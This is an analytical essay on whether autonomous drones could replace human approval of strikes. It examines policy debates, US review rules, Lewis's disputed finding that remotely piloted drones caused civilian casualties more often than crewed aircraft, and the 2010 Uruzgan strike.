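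This is the right kind of test, but his advice to start in easy settings could distort the results. Suppose crews make one wrong strike per 1,000 at sea and 20 per 1,000 in towns, with half their strikes in each setting. Autonomous drones operate only at sea, where they make two wrong strikes per 1,000. The crews' overall rate is 10.5 per 1,000, so the drones look about five times as safe, even though their error rate is twice the crews' at sea, the only setting where both operate. Analysts would have to compare similar missions in similar places, and they would need a very large number of missions to detect a rare fault that the drones share.

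### Claims that machines could do better than people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further than Lewis. In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it does not need to shoot first when it is unsure, and it does not take revenge for dead comrades. Arkin also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe.

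US Navy investigators suspected that scenario fulfillment led the crew of the warship USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013) recounts that the ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them. The Kunar attack looks similar, since the soldiers expected fighters and thought they saw them.

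Both cases support giving people better information. They are weaker support for removing people, because measuring whether an aircraft is climbing is much easier than working out who is on board. Software in sole control of the Vincennes would have spared the airliner only if it had treated the climb as a reason not to fire or recognized the aircraft as civilian. Arkin's argument about fear also applies more to infantry than to drone crews, who are safe thousands of miles away, although they may be afraid for the troops they are protecting.

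Critics reply that robots would lack compassion as well as anger. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that emotions have both restrained people and driven them to atrocities, citing Rwanda and the Balkans. This is a good reply to the claim that emotion makes people safer overall, but it does not show that software would identify targets correctly.

Schmitt and Thurnher, both then teaching at the US Naval War College, focus mainly on whether autonomous weapons are lawful. They argue that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it could never attack lawfully in any of the circumstances it is intended for. Even a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers could lawfully be used against tanks in a remote desert, or launched from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. Using the same weapon on a road with civilian traffic would be illegal. They add that the law cannot hold an autonomous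 weapon to a stricter standard than one that a person operates.

They do see a difficulty with proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software could estimate the harm, because militaries already estimate it with a standard method based on objective data. Judging the advantage is harder because it can change during a war. Destroying a headquarters, for example, may justify more risk to civilians early in a war than after the enemy's forces have collapsed.

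Schmitt and Thurnher oppose a ban, but in practice their position overlaps with the ICRC's. They say a weapon that cannot recognize civilians must at least be confined to an area without civilians, and arguably to a limited time, since few places are always free of them.

### Jamming, speed and staff

The military case for removing human approval is mostly that requiring it would make some weapons too slow or stop them from working. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its crew, and Schmitt and Thurnher expected combat to become too fast for human operators. Armed forces also could not fly thousands of drones if each needed as many people as a single Predator, which Schmitt and Thurnher noted took at least 55 by some estimates.

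Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, describes in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) a US bomb, the CBU-105, that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles. Each munition finds its own vehicle within seconds, so approving every attack would take 40 operators. Work warns that if governments required constant supervision, commanders might go back to unguided weapons, which could do more collateral damage. Half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets.

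Only some of this supports letting software choose targets. The Pentagon classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because an operator has already selected the group of vehicles it attacks. Jamming is a good reason for last-mile autonomy, where a person picks the target before the link fails. It is a weaker reason to send a drone to look for targets by itself, because a drone that aborts when jammed fails its mission but harms nobody. Speed matters most against incoming missiles or large swarms. When the target is a truck parked beside a road, someone usually has time to look at a picture, if the link works.

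The military benefits could still justify some extra risk. Work accepts that autonomous weapons are more likely than semi-autonomous ones to carry out unintended engagements because they select targets completely on their own.

### US and British policy in 2026

Governments have moved toward more autonomy this year. The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

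According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report, US and Russian negotiators got a draft text changed at UN talks in Geneva in September. The draft no longer requires a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike, and it no longer requires the systems to operate predictably and reliably. Losing both requirements is awkward for supporters of Lewis's approach, because proof of reliability is part of what is supposed to make human verification less necessary.

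On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. He wants it to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the US armed forces, MeriTalk reported in *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. A Pentagon memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027, as the target date for the command to start operating. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

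The command is still a proposal. The president can create it under existing law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and Congress may have to pass a law to give the command the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described. Its approved mission is to get large numbers of affordable unmanned systems into service quickly. Those systems could include remotely piloted drones, so creating the command would not by itself remove humans from the loop.

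British defense officials have been considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, quotes one official as saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." That may be true, but an adversary's willingness to accept mistakes does not make a British drone less likely to hit the wrong target.

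### Reviews and testing under the US directive

In the United States, the main official substitute for approving each strike is to review the weapon before anyone uses it. Under Directive 3000.09, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

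Before development, the officials have to verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. Before the weapon enters service, they check the test results, the legal review, the operators' training, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the military later makes substantial changes to the algorithms, the targets or the setting, the weapon needs a new review.

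The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review, so a drone with last-mile autonomy can enter service through the ordinary purchasing process. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The testing rules still apply to exempt weapons, but they require only "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself. Because it does not require comparing a weapon with the crews it replaces, a reviewer could follow every step and still approve a weapon that makes more mistakes than those crews.

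### Limits on time, area and target type

Work explains that the US military has restricted its autonomous weapons to certain classes of target, stored in a library of approved signatures, and has limited the area and duration of their searches. An example is the CAPTOR, a deep-sea mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. It ignored surface ships, no civilians were present at that depth, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The risk of an unintended engagement was therefore extremely low, even with no person involved after the mine was switched on.

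The LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon, was designed to fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have let an operator assist the weapon, but it would also have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

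Shrinking the search area lowers the chance that the weapon will mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. Suppose it searches 62 square miles for launchers, with two civilian trucks per square mile, and its software has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, mistaking one civilian truck in 100 for a launcher. If it examines all 124 trucks and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71 percent. In an area of five square miles, it would examine ten trucks, and the chance would fall to about 10 percent. If it looked only for tanks, and the only civilian vehicle resembling one was a bulldozer, the chance would be 1 percent at the same false alarm rate.

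These limits can greatly reduce the risk without improving the software, but they also rule out many of the missions for which commanders want autonomy. Work presents the LOCAAS as proof that the US military will give up a promising weapon if it is too risky. That is fair, but the safeguard worked by keeping the weapon out of service, so the example does not show that other safeguards can make such a weapon safe to use.

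### Rules for the commanders who use the weapons

The directive gives more guidance on developing autonomous weapons than on when to use them. Deveraux (2026) complains in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, that the directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do. He proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. His proposals are not Army policy.

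Certification would mean special training for people who operate autonomous weapons or plan missions with them. The level of command with authority to launch would depend on the weapon. A division or joint task force might control one that flies deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could launch a less controversial one. Deveraux argues that if trained staff have planned a lawful attack, their planning provides the human judgment that US policy requires.

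To restrict the weapon's use, staff would complete a checklist for every mission. The checklist would set flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack, how long it may operate without contact, and which targets it may hit in each phase of the operation. For accountability, the military would have to investigate unintended engagements and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one it uses for aviation accidents.

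The checklist is the most useful part because it turns a vague duty into decisions that somebody can check afterward. A drone could still attack a bus that drives into the area after the planning is done, even though calling that planning "human judgment" may satisfy the policy. Deveraux also acknowledges that allowing only easily recognized targets, such as tracked vehicles and air defenses, would ease the most pressing international concerns, but he opposes such a sweeping limit because it would make the weapons less useful.

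He also points out that the directive's rule on breaking off or seeking operator input burdens units with unreliable communications. Jamming is one of the main reasons for using autonomous weapons, and it also prevents them from getting input from an operator.

### Safeguards that depend on institutions and staff

The most serious objection to replacing human approval is that the other safeguards work only if institutions keep carrying them out well. A drone that needs approval does not fire when the approver is absent, but one that doesn't need it can fire even if nobody has properly tested its software or updated the intelligence on where civilians live.

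Lewis's own account shows how easily institutions neglect such work. US forces improved their methods for protecting civilians in Iraq in 2005 but did not apply the lessons in Afghanistan, where units faced the same problems. The successful effort after 2009 had strong backing from the commander in Afghanistan. In Washington, a three-star general led a working group on civilian casualties that helped produce a handbook for every soldier deploying to Afghanistan.

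Some safeguards need much less upkeep than others. Once the Navy had chosen a good place for a CAPTOR mine and told friendly submarines about it, the main protections stayed in place. A drone that hunts for trucks needs fresh intelligence for every mission because the traffic keeps changing. The objection is therefore strongest where identifying targets is already hardest.

Since 2025 the Pentagon has weakened some of the offices that do this work. The directive relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to develop standards for realistic tests, approve the test plans for major weapons, and judge whether the results give enough confidence that failures will be rare and limited. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and nonessential functions.

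Earlier that year, the Pentagon had also moved to close its civilian harm mitigation office and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was set up to help commands learn from past strikes. Congress had written the center into law, so the Pentagon could not formally abolish it without Congress. The April 2026 doctrine added material on reducing civilian harm, but people are still needed to put it into practice.

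Smaller offices make it harder to argue that reviews and testing can replace human approval, particularly if the number of autonomous weapons to examine is about to grow. They do not prove that any particular weapon is less safe, since the armed services also do their own testing.

Hegseth has also tried to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo he signed on September 28, he said legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memo allows interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled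 counter-drone guidance*).

The memo covers a fairly favorable case, because the targets are uncrewed, and the Pentagon says the memo does not change the rules for using these weapons. Reusing a sound review also saves time. But if the first reviewers miss a fault, every service that relies on their work could end up with it.

A Senate bill would create a command similar to the one Hegseth wants and give it authority over its own operational tests. The people responsible for getting drones into service quickly would then also run the tests that could delay them.

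## Whether US casualty data show that drones cause more unintended harm

The most cited casualty figure about drones comes from a classified study of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, which Lewis carried out for the US military's Joint Staff. He found that an engagement by a remotely piloted drone was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a crewed aircraft. People decided when to fire in both kinds of engagement.

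The finding contradicted what US officials had been telling the public. In June 2011 John Brennan, then a White House adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death" from US counterterrorism strikes in the previous ten months. President Obama said in May 2013 that "conventional airpower or missiles are far less precise than drones," as quoted in Daily Kos' *Drone strikes more deadly to civilians than fighter jets by a magnitude*. Lewis's figure appeared in the press less than six weeks after Obama's statement.

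### What the public can check

The military released only a summary of the study, in June 2013. Its opening paragraph, which the geographer Derek Gregory reprinted on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, describes drone strikes as "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement." The same year, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, wrote in the military journal *PRISM* that drone operations in Afghanistan were "statistically more likely" to cause civilian casualties, but they gave no figure and cited no data.

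The public learned the details on July 2, when Ackerman's Guardian article, *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (2013), reported an interview with Lewis. Lewis repeated the tenfold figure in CNA's 2014 paper *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* and in his 2018 report on autonomous weapons. All three sources rely on the same study, so they don't confirm one another.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, complained on the blog Duck of Minerva that many newspapers had turned the finding into a claim that drones killed ten times as many civilians. Ackerman's opening sentence also read that way. Carpenter then mistakenly wrote that the summary put total casualties at about the same for both kinds of aircraft, and a reader corrected her in the comments.

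Carpenter was right that outsiders could not evaluate Lewis's study, because they did not know how he had defined a civilian or a casualty, how he had done the analysis, or how he had determined the causes. She wanted the military to release the report and a description of its methods, even if the data stayed secret.

### Incidents and engagements

The summary makes two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Lewis explained them in a reply to Gregory, who published it in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Lewis defined an incident as an engagement that caused civilian casualties. The average number of casualties per incident was about the same for drones and crewed aircraft, but the share of engagements that became incidents was ten times as high for drones.

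Suppose crewed aircraft carry out 1,000 engagements and drones carry out 100. For each type of aircraft, five engagements harm civilians, with four casualties each time. Both types then cause 20 civilian casualties in total, but each decision to use a drone was ten times as likely to result in civilian casualties.

The similar number of casualties per incident is consistent with misidentification as the cause, but does not prove it. Small, accurate weapons should hurt fewer bystanders when a strike on a valid target goes badly. They offer much less protection when a crew mistakes a family's car for a fighter's, because the casualties then depend mostly on how many people are in the car.

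Neither comparison measures unintended engagements directly, since these only partly overlap with civilian casualty incidents.

### How many events are behind the ratio

Lewis has not published how many engagements or incidents he counted. The nearest public figures come from AFCENT, the command that ran the air campaign. Its *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2008-2013 Airpower Statistics* gives 5,411 weapon releases for 2011. Air Force drones released 294 weapons that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013).

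These figures count bombs and missiles, and a single engagement can use several. The 5,411 weapons came from 2,678 flights, or about two per flight. The calendar year also overlaps with only half of Lewis's period. The command's monthly totals from July 2010 to June 2011 add up to 6,119 weapons, including 1,043 in October 2010.

The figures still give a sense of scale. Suppose every weapon released in 2011 was a separate engagement, and that 0.5 percent of crewed engagements and 5 percent of drone engagements harmed civilians. At these rates, which are invented for illustration, there would have been about 26 crewed incidents and 15 drone incidents.

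Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. With 26 crewed and 15 drone incidents, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to 19. If each engagement used two weapons, there would be about 13 crewed and seven drone incidents, and the interval would widen to between 4 and 25. Drones would still look worse, but the tenfold estimate would be rough.

Mistakes in the records could matter more. If investigators removed five of the 15 drone incidents from the list and found ten more crewed incidents, the ratio would fall to just under five.

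The invented rates are at least plausible. By Lewis's count, about 20 percent of US drone strikes in Pakistan killed civilians, and he found that military drone strikes in Afghanistan were less likely to harm them. That puts the drone rate in Afghanistan below 20 percent and the crewed rate below about 2 percent. UN investigators later identified 19 drone strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2013, so a yearly total of about 15 is also plausible.

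The public record of drone strikes soon became less complete. In October 2012, the air command started publishing monthly figures for weapons released by drones. A few months later it stopped and deleted the figures from earlier reports, according to Military Times' *AF removes RPA airstrike number from summary* (2013). Officials said the figures overemphasized strikes, since only about 3 percent of drone flights involved one.

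The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Erased US data shows 1 in 4 missiles in Afghan airstrikes* (2013) replied that this percentage was low because drones flew so many missions. Drones' share of the missiles fired in air strikes had risen from 5 percent in 2011 to 23 percent in January 2013.

The 3 percent figure does show how much the comparison depends on whether harm is measured per engagement or per flight. In 2011, aircraft released a weapon on about 8 percent of close air support flights in Afghanistan. If drones fired on 3 percent of their flights, a tenfold gap per engagement would shrink to roughly fourfold per flight. Someone deciding whether to send a drone on patrol might want the per-flight rate, but the per-engagement rate is more useful for judging how well crews choose their targets.

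### The same measures in Pakistan

Lewis's 2014 paper applied these measures to US drone strikes in Pakistan, using public data that others could check. The data came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the New America Foundation, a US think tank, which both compiled news reports of strikes from 2004 to 2013. Lewis and Vavrichek reprinted the paper in *Rethinking the Drone War* (2016).

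| | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America, confirmed civilians only | New America, counting unknowns as civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes | 383 | 370 | 370 |
| Civilians killed | 416 | 258 | 456 |
| Strikes that killed civilians | 75 | 32 | 75 |
| Share of strikes that killed civilians | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Civilians killed per such strike | 5.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

New America put some of the dead in an "unknown" category. Lewis counted them as civilians because the law of war requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. This reclassification alone more than doubled the share of strikes counted as killing civilians. Outsiders do not know how the Afghanistan study handled such cases. If it classified them differently for drones and crewed aircraft, the ratio could be badly wrong.

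The share of strikes that killed civilians also fell sharply over time, from about two in three before 2008 to one in three in 2008 and 2009 and one in seven or eight from 2010 onward. By 2013 it was below 10 percent. Drones carried out the strikes throughout, so the decline must have come largely from changes in how the United States chose targets and used the aircraft, or from changes in the reporting. In a later report for CNA, Lewis found that the rate of civilian casualties rose in Yemen in 2013 and 2014 while it was falling in Pakistan.

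The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who is dying in Afghanistan's 1,000-plus drone strikes?* (2014) reports that Britain had carried out more than 300 drone strikes in Afghanistan and acknowledged civilian deaths in one of them, which killed four farmers in March 2011. That is about 0.3 percent of strikes, lower than the invented rate for crewed aircraft. The British government may have missed some deaths, but if its count is roughly right, flying a drone from far away does not by itself produce a high casualty rate.

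### Could something else explain the gap?

Drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different kinds of missions. A drone can follow one man for hours and strike when he is in a car or near a house, while a jet might bomb fighters on a hillside. Suppose that, for both types of aircraft, 8 percent of strikes in villages harm civilians and 0.2 percent of strikes on open ground do. If 60 percent of drone strikes but only 4 percent of crewed strikes were in villages, the overall rates would be 4.9 percent for drones and 0.5 percent for crewed aircraft. Differences in missions could therefore account for nearly the whole gap, but only if those differences were extreme.

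The missions might also have favored the drones. Strikes to help troops under fire leave little time to check for civilians. If crewed aircraft carried out more of these strikes, comparing similar missions would make the drones look even worse. The published summary does not indicate whether Lewis adjusted for any of this.

Another possibility is that the military noticed more of the harm that drones did, because a drone can stay overhead and film the aftermath. But Lewis found that assessments from the air often missed civilian casualties, and that checks on the ground were much more reliable. After a drone strike in Kunar in September 2013, the military recorded three civilian deaths, although UN investigators had strong evidence of ten. Strikes by crewed aircraft supporting ground troops may have had more witnesses nearby, which would have made the records of those strikes more complete.

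The undercounting could be large. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites an analysis by John Bohannon, a reporter for Science, which found that the military's estimates of civilian casualties from air strikes in 2009 and 2010 were 74 percent lower than the UN's. Even under the extreme assumption that the military missed 74 percent of incidents involving crewed aircraft and none involving drones, the true ratio would still have been 2.6, rather than ten.

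Inexperience is a more promising explanation. Lewis and Holewinski wrote that drone operators and analysts had received limited training in how to avoid harming civilians, and that demand for more flights competed with time for training. The public statistics fit this only partly. Air Force drones released 257 weapons in Afghanistan in 2009, 279 in 2010 and 294 in 2011, so strikes did not increase suddenly during Lewis's study. The number rose sharply in 2012, to 506. Surveillance flights, however, doubled from about 19,000 in 2009 to 38,000 in 2011. Some of these were by crewed aircraft, but the increase would have meant more work for the people who had to watch the video.

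Lewis may also have compared drones with crewed aircraft at an unusually bad time for drones. An earlier military study of civilian casualties had examined coalition air operations in Afghanistan, and commanders changed their rules in 2010 in response. Jet pilots may have learned those lessons before drone crews did.

Many strikes also cannot be classed neatly as either drone or crewed strikes. Gregory notes that crewed aircraft often attacked targets that drones had found and tracked. If a drone crew misidentified a truck and a helicopter then destroyed it, the mistake would be attributed to crewed aircraft in a count based on which aircraft fired. Counting such mistakes this way would make the drones' record look better than it was.

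### Lewis's explanation

Lewis himself blames the targeting process more than the aircraft. In his 2018 report for CNA, he cites a complex command structure and "stovepipes," or barriers to sharing information between parts of an organization. He also thinks forces adopted inadequate targeting procedures because they believed the drones' sharp cameras and precise weapons would be enough to protect civilians.

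This would explain how an aircraft with better sensors could have a worse record. It also fits Pakistan, where the casualty rate changed greatly while the United States kept using drones. But the Pakistan data cannot show that poor information sharing or overconfidence caused the gap in Afghanistan, and the evidence for that is in the classified study.

Mark Gubrud, whom Gregory quotes, thinks the aircraft itself is part of the problem. He argues that drones use the same targeting equipment and guided weapons as the aircraft they replace, but send their video through a satellite link that reduces its quality, sometimes cuts out, and adds a delay that can prevent a crew from aborting a strike at the last moment. If he is right, better training and command arrangements would remove only part of the gap.

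A footnote in the 2018 report limits Lewis's result to the period and setting he studied. He told Gregory that he would not necessarily expect the same rate elsewhere, but he did expect the risk factors to remain unless someone dealt with them.

### Official claims of precision and later comparisons

Lewis's finding is compatible with some of what officials said about precision. A missile is precise if it lands where the crew aims it, even if the crew aims at the wrong person. Obama's claim about conventional airpower could therefore be true in this sense even if Lewis's ratio was also true. Brennan's claim that nobody had died by accident was about results, and it depended on the government being able to recognize civilian deaths in places where it had few people on the ground.

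In 2016, the US government published an official estimate that its strikes outside the main war zones had killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants and at least 2,372 combatants, according to CSIS's *The New White House Drone Report*. The government acknowledged that nongovernmental organizations generally had much higher estimates of noncombatant deaths. It did not break down its figures by type of aircraft, so they cannot be used to determine whether drones were more precise than other aircraft.

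In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, Zenko and Wolf tested the US government's claim that they are, while acknowledging that no wholly reliable data existed. They concluded that drone strikes in places such as Pakistan and Yemen killed 35 times as many civilians per bomb or missile as air campaigns flown mostly by crewed aircraft. Carpenter (2016) objected that they had compared strikes away from battlefields with ordinary warfare, so the difference might be due to how the United States used drones.

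Barela and Plaw made more detailed criticisms in an article for Just Security. Zenko and Wolf had counted individual weapons for the crewed campaigns but whole strikes for the drone campaigns, although one drone strike often involves several missiles. They had also compared less than two years of recent bombing in Iraq and Syria with more than seven years of drone strikes, including the early years when drone strikes caused most of their harm. Every campaign also used more than one kind of aircraft, and the Yemen campaign included a cruise missile fired from a ship that killed 41 civilians in 2009. Treating that whole campaign as a drone campaign would attribute those deaths to drones.

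The largest problem was the casualty count for Iraq and Syria. By official US figures at the time, the campaigns fought mostly with drones killed more than 59 times as many civilians per strike as the campaign in Iraq and Syria. But the Pentagon had acknowledged only 55 civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, while the monitoring group Airwars reported 1,595. Using the Airwars number would cut the ratio from 59 to about two, but it would bias the comparison in favor of drones unless the official count for the drone campaigns was also replaced.

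Barela and Plaw then compared strikes with strikes from 2014 to 2016, and did not use the Pentagon's low count for only one side. They found that the rate of civilian casualties per strike was 33 percent higher in Iraq and Syria, where crewed aircraft predominated. On this evidence, they described drones as "a little more precise". In their full article for E-International Relations, they added that the data were too sparse and unreliable for a definite conclusion. The comparison is still between different wars, so the 33 percent difference does not reverse Lewis's finding.

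UN figures for Afghanistan avoid that problem because both kinds of aircraft were operating in the same country. Drones killed 45 civilians there in 2013, more than a third of the civilians killed by air strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that drones carried out around a fifth of air strikes there in 2012. These figures suggest that a drone strike killed roughly twice as many civilians, on average, as a strike by another aircraft. The calculation mixes two years and does not adjust for the type of mission. It agrees with Lewis's study that drones did more harm, but the gap is much smaller.

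The pattern in Afghanistan may have changed by 2014 to 2016. Barela and Plaw report that crewed aircraft caused most of the civilian casualties from US air operations there, even though drones flew most of the missions. This does not give a casualty rate per strike, because missions are not the same as strikes. Later official statistics cannot provide separate rates for drones and crewed aircraft either, because the Air Force combined the weapons released by both into one total, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

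US drones in Afghanistan probably caused more unintended harm per engagement than crewed aircraft around 2010 and 2011, because Lewis had access to classified records and few of the rival explanations could plausibly account for a tenfold gap alone. But there is no good public evidence that drones have been consistently worse since then.

### What the figure means for autonomous drones

Lewis compared crewed aircraft with drones flown by crews on the ground. The comparison included no drones whose software selected the targets, so the tenfold ratio can't show whether such drones would have done better or worse than either group.

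The casualty ratio counts against the idea that human approval is enough to keep strikes safe. Drone crews often had plenty of time to watch a target and were in no danger themselves, yet their engagements harmed civilians more often. But the ratio is poor evidence for removing the person, because people also made the decisions in the safer group.

Some of the causes Lewis identified could affect autonomous drones just as much. If one office knows that a truck belongs to a bakery but the planners who program the drone do not, software that recognizes trucks perfectly will still attack the wrong one. Commanders could also become overconfident after seeing good test results and spend less time checking an area for civilians. The problem Gubrud described with satellite video would matter less, because onboard software would not have to wait for images to reach another continent.

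The published finding also doesn't include the number a fair test of an autonomous drone would need most, which is how often human crews harm civilians on similar missions. The finding is a ratio, and it would be the same whether drone crews harmed civilians in 5 percent of engagements and crewed aircraft in 0.5 percent, or the rates were 1 percent and 0.1 percent. An autonomous drone that harmed civilians in 1 percent of engagements would be five times as safe as the drone crews in the first case and no safer in the second. In both cases it would be more dangerous than the crewed aircraft.

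## How distance and divided teams led to mistaken US drone strikes

A drone crew can watch a target for hours and still attack the wrong people, and casualty rates do not explain why. The US military investigated three such mistakes, in Uruzgan in 2010, Sangin in 2011 and Kabul in 2021. The Uruzgan case offers the most detail because the Army's file on it runs to more than 2,000 pages and is largely public. In all three cases, people chose the target and gave the order to fire, so anything the cases imply about autonomous drones is inference.

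### Uruzgan, February 2010

At about 3 a.m. on February 21, 2010, a US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed outside Khod, a village in Uruzgan Province, to look for a Taliban bomb factory. They learned from intercepted radio calls that insurgents were gathering to attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of a US gunship noticed vehicles driving toward the village. When the gunship ran low on fuel, the crew of a Predator drone took over watching the vehicles.

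The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, including students, shopkeepers, and families taking children to visit relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had persecuted, and they were traveling together for safety.

The Americans watching the vehicles worked in several places, according to Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (1)* in Geographical Imaginations. The Predator's pilot, its camera operator and a mission intelligence coordinator were at an Air Force base in Nevada. Image analysts, known as screeners, watched the same video in Florida. They could type messages to the coordinator in Nevada and to a Special Forces command post at Kandahar, but they had no radio link to the troops in Khod. An air controller there spoke to the Predator pilot by radio and passed on what he heard to the ground commander, who had to decide whether to attack vehicles he could not see.

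*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory's account of the next three hours on Geographical Imaginations, describes several chances to correct the mistake. At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child beside a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two children. The Predator crew did not believe them. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the pilot told the air controller, he called them "two possible children" and reported a possible rifle in the same message.

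About two hours later, the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed that they were around 12 without asking the screeners. The screeners agreed, then cut their count to one adolescent. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. So the ground force did hear about children, but by then the reports described fewer and older children, with less certainty.

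Shortly before 7 a.m., two US jets flew low enough to be heard, and the vehicles turned away from Khod and headed west. The screeners concluded that the vehicles were leaving and wrote to Nevada that they were too far from the troops to be circling around to attack from the side. The coordinator replied that the jets had spooked them. Nobody told the air controller what the screeners thought. The pilot later told investigators that continuing to treat the vehicles as a possible threat was the "most conservative call" because it protected the troops. This surprised one investigator, who took a conservative call to mean holding fire.

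The command post at Kandahar had the video and the screeners' messages, and could have intervened. The captain on duty overnight had been in the job for three weeks, and he did not wake the three more senior officers. At about 7:35 a.m. a more experienced captain took over, noticed that the vehicles were moving away, and went to get a military lawyer. The lawyer advised that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike. One of his reasons was that anyone who looked like a child in such poor video must be fairly young. The officers at Kandahar then agreed to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

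The ground commander never learned of this plan. His satellite radio was probably off to save its batteries. Reaching him would have required staff in Kandahar to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada, the pilot to radio the controller, and the commander to switch on a phone. Meanwhile, he believed that the vehicles were completing an encirclement of his force. He told investigators that he had reported his decision to attack, but they could not confirm this because the transcripts they had stopped at 6:50 a.m.

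At 8:46 a.m. two Army Kiowa helicopters attacked all three vehicles. Village elders identified 23 dead, while the Army's investigators counted 15 or 16 (Holder, 2021, *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*). Another 12 people were wounded. One investigator calculated that the vehicles had been about 5.5 kilometers from Khod when the Americans first saw them and 15 kilometers from it when the missiles hit.

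### Why the helicopter crews stopped firing

The Kiowa crews could not see the Predator's video, and what they had heard was badly distorted. The ground commander had asked for air cover as a precaution, but the request reached the helicopter base as a call from troops already in a fight. The lieutenant leading the pair of Kiowas reported that he was on his way to help against 35 to 50 Taliban who had two or three trucks carrying heavy weapons. Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain*, quoted by Dead Wild Roses (2015), adds that the crews were told of 21 men and some weapons but not of any children or adolescents.

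The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) cites the Army's finding that the crews fired missiles and rockets, then stopped when they saw brightly colored clothing, which suggested women and children. This is good evidence of what a person on the scene can add. The crews noticed something that contradicted everything they had heard, understood what it meant, and could act on it without asking anyone in Nevada or Kandahar.

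But they noticed only after they had hit all three vehicles. They then stopped, though nobody knows how many lives that saved. The air controller had told them to wait out of earshot so that the people in the vehicles would not scatter. Waiting there also kept them from looking closely before they fired.

They had the advantage of being closer, but the view had also changed. Once the survivors were outside the vehicles, the Predator crew also began to doubt the target. They thought it odd that nobody ran, and one remarked that the passengers had worn black at every earlier stop and that colored clothing appeared only after the strike, according to transcripts in CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*. Within six minutes of the attack, someone reported seeing women. A person on the scene before the strike might have noticed them sooner, but only by getting close enough to see into the vehicles or by making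 the passengers get out, as the officers at Kandahar had planned.

### How much of the blame belongs to the Predator crew

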